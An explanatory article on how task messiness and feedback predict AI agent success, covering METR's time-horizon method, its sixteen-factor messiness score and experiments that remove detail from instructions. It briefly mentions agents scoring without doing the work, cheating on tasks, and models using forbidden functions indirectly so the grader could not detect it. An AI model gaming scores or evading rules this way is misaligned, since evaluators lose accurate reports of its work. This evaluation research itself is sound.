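# Task messiness and feedback quality as measured predictors of AI agent success

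## How agent success is measured and where feedback enters

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line, to carry out a task in many steps. Researchers often describe an agent's capability by the length of the tasks it can finish, meaning the time a skilled person needs for the same work. Length leaves much of the difference in success unexplained, since an agent may almost always finish one hour-long task and almost never finish another. Agents tend to do worse when the instructions are vague, when the agent cannot check its own progress, or when only an expert can judge the result. Task messiness is the degree to which a task has these features, which clean test problems lack.

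The question matters for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Some of that work is easy to check. If researchers already have a set of answers labelled honest or deceptive, a program can score a new lie detector against it in seconds. But experts have to judge whether a proposed test for deception measures deception or something easier to measure, and they may disagree.

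### Benchmarks, success rates and human baselines

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measurements of task length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced its method. In the basic set-up, the model writes one command, a surrounding program (the scaffold) runs it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its allowance.

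A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, nearly all from software work, and ran each agent about eight times on each one. The shortest tasks take a person a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. One of the longest takes eight hours and involves speeding up a program that tests trading strategies on past data. The success rate is the share of attempts that meet the success criterion, the condition a result must satisfy to count as a success. Where a task gives partial scores, a threshold turns the score into a pass or a fail. For the eight-hour research tasks, the threshold was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. A success rate can also describe work outside a benchmark. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents finish the company's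 own research tasks unaided.

The human baseline is the measured time or score of a skilled person on the same task. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours of work, mostly by professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is less distorted by a few very slow attempts than an ordinary mean is. For 21 tasks they had to use researchers' estimates instead. They excluded failed attempts, which were common on the two suites that hold the longer tasks, where only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. They think this exclusion probably makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are.

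The people who set these times also start without background knowledge of the task. On a handful of real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain that code. The agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore describes a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer, rather than for an experienced employee.

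Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the sample of people is tiny and biased and that the tasks are contrived. The sampling objection is serious for anyone who reads a time horizon as a literal number of hours, but it matters less for comparisons between tasks. If the baseliners were all too slow by the same factor, every task length would be too long by that factor, and tasks of equal length would still be equal. But comparisons would be distorted if the baseliners were especially slow on messy tasks.

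His complaint about the tasks is harder to answer, because maintaining a benchmark tends to make it cleaner. When METR (2026) revised its suite, it raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also changed or removed tasks, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring code had errors, or an agent could easily score points without doing the work. These changes are sensible, but they remove some of the vagueness that someone studying messiness would want to keep. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues more generally that when a program has to judge success or failure, people tend to choose clear-cut tasks.

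### The time-horizon formula

Kwa and colleagues relate success to task length with one equation:

p = σ((log h − log t) · β)

The researchers model the probability p that an agent completes a task as p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where t is the time the task takes a human. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the human time length of tasks it completes half the time. The slope β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The researchers measure t, observe the agent's successes and failures, and fit h and β separately for each agent.

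Take an agent with h = 240 minutes and β = 0.86. On a 60-minute task:

- log 240 − log 60 = log 4 ≈ 1.386
- 1.386 × 0.86 ≈ 1.192
- σ(1.192) ≈ 0.77, so the agent should succeed about 77% of the time.

For an agent with a four-hour horizon at 50% reliability, the difference on a 48-minute task is log 5 ≈ 1.609, the product is about 1.384, and the success rate is 80%. Its 80% horizon is therefore 48 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. This is in line with the measurements by Kwa and colleagues, who found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon across their models. On an eight-hour task, the same agent would succeed about 36% of the time.

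The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. METR notes that agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The horizon also applies only to the kind of task used in the fit. If the agent in the example succeeded on only half of a messier set of 60-minute tasks, its horizon on those tasks would be one hour, a quarter of the headline figure. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Its most recent measurements are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

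### Four things that "feedback" can mean

People who say agents need good feedback may mean the instructions, the checks available during the work, the grading afterwards or the training long before. A simple programming job can include all four. Suppose a shop wants a script that merges twelve monthly sales files into one and drops duplicate orders. In the starting version, the instructions define a duplicate (same order number, keep the later row), and the agent has a test command that compares its output for January with a correct file. A program grades the final result, and the developer has trained the model on thousands of similar exercises.

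If the instructions are shortened to "tidy up the sales files", the grading program still checks for one file with no repeated order numbers, but the agent has to guess that criterion. For example, it has to decide whether a customer who bought the same lamp twice in one day is a duplicate. If the January test is still there, the agent can infer part of the rule from it. Clear instructions and good checks can partly substitute for each other, so a study that removes detail from the instructions should report which checks it left in place.

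An agent with exact instructions but no test command has no easy way to find out whether it has followed them. It lacks mid-task feedback, the information that tells an agent while it works whether it is on the right track. Here, a task is easy to verify when the agent itself can check its result quickly and with little effort as it goes. Kwa and colleagues saw the effect of missing checks in the transcripts of their runs, where all the models often had difficulty telling whether their solution was correct. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length asked the agent to guess a hidden function that it could not query freely. A program scored both tasks at the end, but the agent could not use that score while it worked.

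An agent may also have a way to check its work and not use it. Kwa and colleagues attributed 16 of 32 failed runs by o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, to abandoning the task too early, a category that includes submitting a solution without checking it.

The next comparison restores the test and changes only the grader. All 170 tasks used automatic scoring, in which a program grades the finished result without human judgement. Under human review, a person decides whether the result is usable. The shop's programmer might reject a script that produces a perfect file, because it contains this year's file names and will break in January. The agent's measured success rate is then lower, even though it may have written the same script in both cases.

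Kwa and colleagues used human review for the repository issues. A maintainer gave a solution 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before it could be merged, 0.75 if there were only quibbles, and 1 if it could be merged as it was. The correlation between maintainers' scores was 88 to 91%, compared with 50 to 60% for contractors. Human review is thus closer to what an employer cares about but noisier, especially when the reviewer does not know the project.

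Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that people at work may disagree about whether a finished task was done well. A program can settle at least part of this question for the sales script, but experts must assess the result of a judgement task because no program can settle whether it is good. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one of METR's recent tasks was to design a new AI evaluation, which METR's researchers then scored.

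The remaining change is to the model's earlier training, while the shop's files, instructions, test and grader stay the same. In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a model attempt a task many times and strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. The training signal is the automatic reward from which a model learned a kind of task before anyone tested it. Two models may be given the same sales files, one after thousands of rewarded exercises in merging data and the other after none. Kwa and colleagues suggest that such training could explain why horizons may have grown faster since 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found an acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Programs can easily check whether work in both fields is correct, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that progress may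 not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify.

A test suite that lets an agent check its script also lets a developer assign rewards in training and a benchmark score the result. Agents may therefore do well on easy-to-verify tasks for at least two reasons. They may be catching their own mistakes as they work, or training may have made them good at such tasks, even when they can't check their work. If self-correction is the reason, giving an agent a test for an unfamiliar kind of task should help immediately, but if training is the reason, the test will help little until a developer has trained a model with it. A researcher can begin to separate the two by taking the tests away from an agent that has trained on such tasks and measuring how far its success rate falls.

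### Task length, correlation and experiment

The effect of messiness is easily confused with the effect of task length. Kwa and colleagues compared the human time for their tasks with METR's messiness score, a count of up to 16 messy features, and found that the two rise together, with very few short tasks scoring high. A raw comparison of messy and clean tasks is therefore misleading. For the earlier agent with h = 240 and β = 0.86, if clean tasks take people 30 minutes and messy ones take 240, the formula gives 86% success on the clean tasks and 50% on the messy ones. This 36-point gap would appear even if messiness did no harm.

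To control for task length, Kwa and colleagues subtract the success rate it predicts from the observed rate and call the difference the excess success rate. Messiness, or any other proposed predictor, has to help explain this difference to add anything to length. Tasks of similar length can differ widely in success rate. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Different models also tend to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks (the average correlation of their excess success rates is 0.38), so at least part of the variation that length doesn't explain comes from the tasks rather than from individual models.

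Vague instructions slow people down too, and the extra time is counted in the task length t. Comparing tasks of the same length therefore captures only the harm that messiness does to agents beyond the harm it does to people, and it will understate how much an agent's success falls when a particular task gets messier.

Even with that adjustment, comparing different tasks shows only a correlation. Tasks without a built-in check may also be the ones that involve obscure software, or the ones for which developers had no training signal, and any of these could be the cause. An experiment changes one feature of a task and runs the same agent on both versions. The correlation may be enough to forecast where agents will fail, but someone deciding whether to spend a week writing tests for an agent needs the experiment.

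Kwa and colleagues tested a messier version of one task, which was to find a fact in a folder of research papers. The original prompt began "According to the AR report". In the messier version, they replaced the folder names with random numbers and the file names with meaningless ones, and told the agent only that the answer was somewhere in the folder. The human completion time rose from 24 to 53 minutes. The formula that predicts success from human time implied that o1, whose horizon was about 39 minutes, would succeed less often on the longer version. Its success rate instead rose from 34% to 50%.

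With about a hundred runs on a single task, chance may account for some of that rise, and Kwa and colleagues changed the names and the prompt together, so the effect of each can't be separated. The transcripts suggest that slightly wrong wording in the original prompt misled o1. It often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the document used the name "ARA report", and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more broadly and found the document more often.

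## METR's sixteen-factor messiness score

The renamed files changed one task for one model, and the result went against expectation. Kwa and colleagues looked at about a hundred tasks to see whether messy features usually hurt agents. They had noticed in the transcripts that agents struggled when an environment gave no clear feedback or when the agents had to search for relevant information. So they counted such features in each task and checked whether the count predicted failure after allowing for task length.

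The analysis dates from March 2025, and a later version added models released that spring. The strongest of these, OpenAI's o3, had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) gives about 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. The messiness results describe agents from 2023 to 2025, and newer agents may not have the same weaknesses.

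### What the score counts

Kwa and colleagues scored two of their three groups of tasks. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people from about a minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research tasks of eight hours each. Kwa and colleagues left out the third group, 66 single-step tasks that take people less than a minute.

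They chose factors that they expected to be more common in real work than in benchmarks and to affect how well agents do. Two of METR's contractors and one researcher marked each factor as present or absent in each task, and the messiness score is the number present. Sorted by what they concern, the sixteen factors are:

| Concern | Factor | A labeller marks it present if |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback during the work | No provided check | the task offers no way to check the answer or score midway, so checking takes real effort |
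| | Unclear cause and effect | the agent has trouble telling whether an important effect came from its own actions |
| Success criterion | Not purely automatic scoring | a program alone does not settle the score |
| | Partly hidden scoring | the instructions leave out part of what counts, and the agent can't be sure what to do as a result |
| | Unstated purpose | a result could meet the stated conditions and still be useless, and the grading checks for this |
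| Costly mistakes | Limited resource | success depends on careful use of something that runs out, such as a few queries to a checker |
| | Hard to reset | the agent can't easily return to the starting state |
| | Irreversible mistakes | a weaker professional would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering the achievable score in the first half of the work |
| Changing surroundings | Dynamic environment | the surroundings change in ways that matter even if the agent does nothing |
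| | Exploited weaknesses | an opponent takes advantage of poor choices |
| | Real-time coordination | the agent must coordinate with others or run several live processes at once |
| Realism and novelty | Real-life source | the task comes from real work or represents it, and nobody has deliberately simplified it |
| | Information seeking | the agent must find out something it could not know in advance |
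| | Novel situation | an unusual constraint causes much of the difficulty |
| Changes to the agent | Self-modification | the agent must alter part of itself, build itself a tool, or create data for doing so |
| | Self-improvement | the agent must make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks |

Some of the definitions are narrower than their names suggest. A question about the number of days in March 2022 doesn't have partly hidden scoring, even if it doesn't mention scoring, because the expected answer is clear. Unstated purpose covers cases such as a request for a good small language model, where a model could reach the required accuracy but be useless because it takes a minute to produce each token.

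Only two of the sixteen factors directly concern mid-task feedback, and three more concern the success criterion. The score therefore broadly measures how awkward a task is, and a task can score highly even if the agent can check every step. For example, an agent might have a complete set of tests but still face a dynamic environment, an opponent and a limited resource.

The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the paper.

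### From task length to a slope

A task on which agents succeed 40% of the time, when its length predicts 60%, has an excess success rate of −20 percentage points. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a straight line through the HCAST tasks, relating excess success to the messiness score m:

excess success ≈ a − 0.081 × m

Here a is a constant, and each additional factor is associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. Suppose an agent has to write a script for each of two programming tasks, and each task would take a skilled person an hour. The first comes with example files to test the script against. The second has no provided check, its scoring is partly hidden, and the incoming data changes while the agent works. If the tasks are otherwise alike, they differ by three factors, so their predicted success rates differ by 3 × 8.1 ≈ 24 percentage points. If agents succeed on the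 first 70% of the time, they should succeed on the second about 46% of the time.

Making a clean task three times as long would lower the agent's success by about the same amount, if success falls with length as steeply as in the earlier example (β = 0.86). An agent that reaches a given success rate on one-hour clean tasks might then reach the same rate on tasks this messy only if they take about twenty minutes.

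The fit has an R² of 0.251, so differences in messiness account for about a quarter of the variation in excess success, a substantial share for a crude count. Kwa and colleagues give no margin of error for the slope, but the R² and the number of tasks allow a rough estimate. Treating all 97 HCAST tasks as independent gives a 95% range of about 5 to 11 points per factor. But many of the tasks are variants of each other, such as crosswords of different sizes. Treating the 46 families of similar tasks as the independent units widens the range to about 4 to 12 points, so three extra factors could lower excess success by anywhere from 12 to 37 points.

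The 8.1 figure is also ambiguous. The caption to the messiness chart defines excess success as observed minus predicted, as above, but in another appendix Kwa and colleagues divide this difference by the predicted rate. If the regression used the second definition, each factor would lower success by 8.1% of the predicted rate, so three factors would take about 15 points off a predicted rate of 60%, rather than 24. The caption describes the data that the regression uses, so the first definition is more likely.

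The straight line also can't hold for much messier tasks. Kwa and colleagues call it a linear approximation, meant to show roughly how large the effect is. A task with a score of 12 is 8.8 points above the average, so the line would put its success rate 71 percentage points below that of an average task of the same length. If agents complete the average task half the time, the result is a negative success rate. The true relationship must flatten out somewhere, but no task scored above 8, so the data can't show where.

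### Progress on cleaner and messier tasks

A gap between clean and messy tasks is less worrying for forecasts if agents improve equally fast on both. Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a less messy half and a messier half. On tasks that take people under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. They found no sign of slower progress or a plateau on the messier half.

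Equal gains would mean that agents still reach a given success rate on messy tasks, but later. A rise of 40 points in 28 months is about 1.4 points a month, so the 24-point gap associated with three extra messiness factors corresponds to a delay of around 17 months in this period. This conversion is rough because progress was not perfectly steady and the gap comes from a different calculation.

Equal gains in percentage points can hide different rates of improvement, however. If success rates rose from 10% to 50% on the messier half and from 40% to 80% on the cleaner half, both would gain 40 points. But the time-horizon formula uses the logarithm of the odds of success, which would rise by 2.2 on the messier half and 1.8 on the cleaner half. On that scale, agents would have improved faster on the messier tasks. The cleaner half is also closer to the 100% limit, so the gap has to close eventually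 if the messier half keeps improving.

The narrow range of messiness in the split is a bigger problem for forecasts. Scores average 3.2 and none exceeds 8, so the messier half consists mostly of tasks with moderate scores. The comparison suggests that a few extra messiness factors didn't slow progress, but it can't show whether the same is true of research tasks that score 12.

Witkin draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same split. No model in the original release succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and he argues that this should have been METR's headline result because those tasks are more realistic. The messier half also contains more of the long tasks, so the 30% figure overstates the harm done by messiness alone. But it is closer to what an employer needs when estimating how often an agent would succeed on realistic work, whatever the cause of failure. The figure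 covers only models from early 2025 or before.

### What went wrong in failed runs

Kwa and colleagues also read a random sample of failed runs, 31 by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, and put each into one category. The largest change was in repeating failed actions, such as rerunning a command that produces the same error, which accounted for 12 of GPT-4's failures and only 2 of o1's. Premature abandonment rose from 8 to 16. Poor planning or choice of tools accounted for 4 of GPT-4's failures and 6 of o1's, and mistakes in reasoning or mental arithmetic for 6 and 7. One failure in each sample fit none of the categories.

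The drop in repeated actions suggests that o1 used feedback much better than GPT-4, which often failed to act on error messages, a simple kind of mid-task feedback. The rise in abandonment is harder to interpret because the numbers are small and o1 solved more of the easy tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. Kwa and colleagues mention that this difference in difficulty may explain the rise, and also that the pattern may be peculiar to o1.

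The categories describe what the agent did wrong, so they can't establish which features of the task led to the mistake. The best evidence on that comes from the two hidden-function tasks, "blackbox" and "symbolic regression", in which the agent can't test the function freely. A programmer would normally test a guess and revise it repeatedly, but here the agent has to learn more from each test. Without an easy way to check its answer, it may not know when it is right.

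These tasks fit the idea that agents need feedback that is easy to get, but the tasks combine several factors from the list. The probes are a limited resource, wasting them could be an irreversible mistake, and the agent has to seek information about an unfamiliar function. Models of that time may also have been bad at guessing a function from a few data points, and two examples aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

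In other transcripts, agents guessed before looking for information. The instructions for one task told agents that they could read about a programming interface in a local document, but agents typically guessed how the interface worked and opened the document only after an error. In a security exercise, agents had to open a file with an unknown text encoding. They tried one encoding after another, and the researchers never saw an agent run the standard command that identifies it. The errors eventually sent the agents in the right direction. When a wrong guess produces no error, as often happens in data analysis, nothing prompts the agent to go back and read the document.

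### Selection, overlap and length

The regression can't establish that messiness causes failure. Kwa and colleagues chose the factors partly because they thought agents found them hard, which makes the slope look steeper than it should. A list of factors drawn up after watching agents fail will probably predict those failures. Kwa and colleagues call the factors "at least somewhat adversarially selected" against the models of the time, and they warn that adjustments based on the score may work less well for models released long before or after the analysis.

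The labels may add to the problem. Several definitions require difficult guesses, such as how likely a weaker professional is to make an irreversible mistake, and Kwa and colleagues don't report how often the three labellers agreed. Kwa and colleagues wrote the shortest tasks without looking at model performance, but mention no such precaution for the messiness labels. A labeller who knows that agents fail a task may be quicker to find something messy about it, which would make the slope too steep. Random labelling errors would make it too shallow.

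The score also gives each factor the same weight, although they are unlikely to matter equally, and one feature of a task can count several times. Suppose a task allows only five queries to a checker. This limit counts as a limited resource. It may also make the task hard to reset and allow irreversible mistakes, since the agent can't get a wasted query back. The task then scores three points for a single restriction, and the line predicts a success rate 24 percentage points lower. Removing the limit would remove all three points. Another task might get its three points from a changing environment, an opponent and a novel constraint, and removing one of these would leave the other two.

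A more serious problem is that messier tasks tend to be longer, so the slope can be trusted only if the recorded task lengths are right. Those lengths are least reliable for long tasks. Leaving out failed human attempts probably makes long tasks look shorter than they are, and according to METR, most of them have no human baseline.

A messy task might take eight hours but be recorded as taking four. For the earlier agent with a four-hour horizon, the formula predicts a 50% success rate from the recorded length and 36% from the true length. If the agent succeeds 36% of the time, the task shows an excess of −14 points. The line attributes a drop of that size to almost two messiness factors, but here the wrong length caused all of it. If researchers instead overestimated the lengths of long tasks, the error would hide some of the effect of messiness.

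Finally, several factors hardly varied. Every task had automatic scoring, so the analysis provides almost no evidence about tasks that need human review. The definition could arguably include tasks with a rule that the scoring program doesn't check. For example, one RE-Bench task forbids certain functions, and some models used them indirectly in a way that the program could not detect. But checking whether a rule was followed is very different from judging the quality of the work, and the regression used only the HCAST tasks.

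Kwa and colleagues also report that none of the tasks required interaction with other autonomous agents. Few HCAST tasks depended on a limited resource, very few punished a single mistake, and most environments changed only when the agent acted. The slope must come mainly from the factors that did vary, so there is no good reason to assume that human review or real-time coordination would also lower success by 8 points.

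### The search for effects of single factors

Kwa and colleagues report one slope for the total score and none for individual factors, so a researcher deciding what to fix in a task can't tell which factors matter. Their data are probably insufficient to estimate sixteen separate slopes. If one factor were present in 20 of the 97 HCAST tasks and excess success had a standard deviation of 30 points, the factor's estimated effect would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way. A true effect of 8 points would then usually be indistinguishable from zero. The total score's effect is easier to detect because the score combines many weak signals. METR acknowledges that it has too little data for some analyses of subsets, because making tasks and timing people on them was expensive.

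The nearest thing to a test of single factors is *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, an online post from 2026. The "capabilities spike" is the observation that agents are much stronger on some kinds of task than on others. Its author placed an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, inside each HCAST and RE-Bench task, gave it the same tools as an agent solving the task, and had it grade about 25 yes-or-no factors. These were new labels and did not use METR's sixteen, but many of them concern feedback much more precisely. For example, the grader had to decide:

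- whether the agent could check its exact score cheaply and as often as it liked
- whether it could at least check a reasonable substitute for the score
- whether it got useful information such as error messages or test results along the way
- whether it could recover from any mistake
- whether small improvements would show up in the score.

The author compared these factors with how far agents' success rates departed from what task length predicted, averaged over four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The results were mostly null. The three factors the author had named in advance as most promising had small effects, one of them in the wrong direction. Only one factor in the wider set, whether the agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew, reached statistical significance in the expected direction. It did so barely, and on only one of three measures.

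If easy checking were the main reason agents succeed on these tasks, the results should have shown some sign of it. But the confidence intervals were wide, so the null result is compatible with a moderate effect. The author suggests other possible reasons for it. All the tasks are software tasks with automatic scoring, so they may differ too little in how easy they are to check. An agent that cheats gets zero even on a task it could have solved honestly, which blurs the comparison. The grader saw each task as an agent would, without a model solution that might have shown how much new thinking the task needed.

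The two analyses also cover different agents. Models from 2026 may have overcome weaknesses that were common in 2024, in which case a count that predicted failure then would be less predictive now. METR's total score may also have predicted failure because it reflected the labellers' general impression of how hard a task would be for an agent, rather than because of any individual feature, but neither dataset is enough to test this.

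The author still believes in the capabilities spike. His or her best guess is that agents do well on tasks that resemble their training, and on tasks where they can improve a solution in small steps while watching a score. Feedback would then matter, but only in combination with familiar methods, and a yes-or-no label for whether a task is easy to check might not capture this effect on its own.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

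All of these calculations rely on the formula that predicts success from task length. Any systematic errors in that formula carry over into the excess success rate, where they may be mistaken for effects of messiness.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined the formula using METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Their approach comes from item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimate how able students are and how hard questions are from the same set of answers. Here the models are the students and the tasks are the questions:

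log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ

In this equation, p is the probability that a model completes a task, α is the model's ability, θ is the task's difficulty for AI models, and β sets how quickly success falls as difficulty rises. Difficulty in turn has three parts:

θ = f(log t) + a shared effect for similar tasks + an effect for the individual task

The function f converts human time t into typical difficulty for a model. METR's formula in effect assumes that f is linear in log t, so each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian allow any f that never decreases as t increases.

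The resulting curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is, on average, hardly more difficult for a model than one that takes 4 minutes. An increase in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller step than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. When fitted repeatedly to about four fifths of the task families and used to predict results on the rest, the curve did better than the straight line on all twelve measures.

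The bend could badly distort a measure of excess success. For a model with a 15-minute horizon and the same slope as before, the straight-line formula predicts a success rate of 76% on a 4-minute task and 39% on a 25-minute task. If the two tasks are equally hard and the model succeeds 57% of the time on both, the short task has an excess of −19 points and the longer one +18. If the short task has one messiness factor and the longer task has four, a regression on these two tasks would show messiness raising success by 37 points over three factors. That error is large enough to hide a real loss of 24 points.

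Above 30 minutes the error may go the other way. Difficulty rises more steeply there than a single straight line fitted to all the data, so the longest tasks may be harder than the formula predicts. These tasks are also often the messiest, so lower-than-predicted success on them would make messiness look more harmful than it is. Nguyen and Fithian don't study messiness. The net effect on the slope of −0.081 is unclear and depends on how messy tasks are distributed across task lengths.

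This problem mainly affects the older models. The improvement from using a curve came mainly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for the strongest models the curve and the straight line nearly coincide. But many of the models in the messiness analysis had horizons in that range. Kwa and colleagues put Claude 3 Opus at about 6 minutes, and both GPT-4o and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 at about 9.

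The short single-step tasks add to the problem. They are absent from the messiness regression, but they help determine the curve that predicts success on the HCAST tasks. The same GPT-4 model succeeded on 97% of the single-step tasks and 30% of the HCAST tasks. Kwa and colleagues noted a jump in success rates at the boundary between the two suites, so a smooth curve has to compromise between them.

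The kinds of task that happen to be common at each length may produce bends like this one. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) identifies the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty in time horizons, ahead of the choice of formula. Only about 230 tasks cover the range from one second to more than 20 hours, and they differ in topic and messiness. If most of the 4-minute tasks were unusually messy and most of the 25-minute ones unusually tidy, success rates would be similar at both lengths even if messiness and length each made tasks harder.

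A researcher could test this by adding the messiness score to the difficulty equation in Nguyen and Fithian's model, next to f(log t), and estimating both together. The coefficient on the score would measure what messiness adds once the formula allows for the bend. The fitted curve and chance don't fully explain success. If they did, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%, so something about the individual task or its match with the AI model usually decides the outcome.

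Such a test would still depend on the human times. For 29% of the tasks, Nguyen and Fithian used an expert's value because human attempts were missing or unusable. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) used repeated runs to test whether agents become more likely to fail as they get further into a task. For five leading models in METR's original data, the results suggested that they do, under certain assumptions. In the newer data, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao also notes that the original pattern could arise because human time is a loose measure of difficulty, and that distinguishing between these explanations would require experiments on the same task at several lengths. Measuring the effect of messiness requires controlled experiments for the same reason.

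## Experiments that remove detail from the instructions

In controlled experiments, several groups have taken a task that agents can often complete, removed part of the instruction, and run the agents again with the same files and success criterion. A large fall in success must therefore come from the missing detail.

Incomplete instructions are common in practice. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, analysed 100 recorded sessions between users and agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project.

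### How far success falls

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with instructions from three existing benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (tasks that require several external tools), TheAgentCompany (office work in a simulated software company) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real code). A language model split each instruction into pieces of information and classified each piece as a goal, a constraint on how to do the work, an input to use, or background context. The researchers then deleted one or two pieces to produce 285 reduced instructions.

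They also tried replacing a piece with vague or generic wording. In paraphrase, the versions of one spreadsheet task were:

| Version | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Original | Make a formatted copy of this sheet. Give the header cells a sky-blue background, using this exact colour code, and centre all values horizontally. |
| Deleted | Make a formatted copy of this sheet. Change the background colour of the header cells, and make sure all values are in their cells. |
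| Vague | Make a formatted copy of this sheet. Give the header cells a particular shade of blue, and centre all values. |
| Generic | Make a formatted copy of this sheet. Give the header cells an appropriate colour, and align all values suitably. |

Pu and colleagues tested up to five models per benchmark, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and used each benchmark's own scoring. They counted a task as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The average pass rates were:

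| Benchmark | Full instruction | Reduced instruction | Reduced, but the agent can ask questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |

These falls don't show how much a typical vague instruction lowers success rates, because Pu and colleagues chose the mix of instructions. Agents had failed every trial run on half of the MCP-Atlas instructions, compared with 31% for SWE-Bench Pro, which probably explains part of the difference between the two benchmarks. They also kept only MCP-Atlas tasks that three reference models had passed, so the starting success rate was bound to be close to 100%.

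Making details vague lowered success more than deleting them. On the TheAgentCompany tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 30% of the instructions with deleted details and 19% of those with vague ones. Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "the file" leads agents to make a confident wrong assumption, while a missing detail is easier to notice.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *AM-Bench*. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 command-line and office tasks. One was the full version, and in each of the other six the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four different scaffolds, for 20,160 runs. A run counted as a success only if programs confirmed that the agent had finished the task and kept to the rules of the full version.

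| Version | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Across the six reduced versions, success averaged about 20%, 57 percentage points below the full version. Missing details hurt more than ambiguous ones every time. The two studies probably disagree because they mean different things by a missing detail. When Pu and colleagues delete the colour from the spreadsheet task, the agent still has an instruction to format a sheet. When Huang and colleagues remove the goal from a file-counting task, the instructions identify the file but not the required output. Their agents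 also received no answers to questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask counted as not finishing.

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the two highest success rates of the five models when instructions were complete and the two lowest when detail was removed. When the context was unclear, agents used about 60% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) than with complete instructions, perhaps because they had to search through and compare possible sources.

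Two experiments from 2025 had similar results. The first used *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark based on reports, spreadsheets, slides and other work by professionals in 44 occupations. The researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Human experts then compared GPT-5's work with a professional's, and preferred it less often than when GPT-5 had the full prompts. GPT-5 mainly struggled to work out the context. The paper plots the win rates but doesn't give the size of the drop in the text. The experiment used an earlier version of the benchmark, so its results can't be compared with the paper's main results.

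*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, which come from real bug reports and feature requests. The researchers told GPT-4o to summarize each report, leaving out anything that would let an agent solve it. The summaries kept about 18% of the original words. Six models, from Llama 3.1 70B to Claude Sonnet 4, attempted the problems, and their results were graded with the benchmark's tests.

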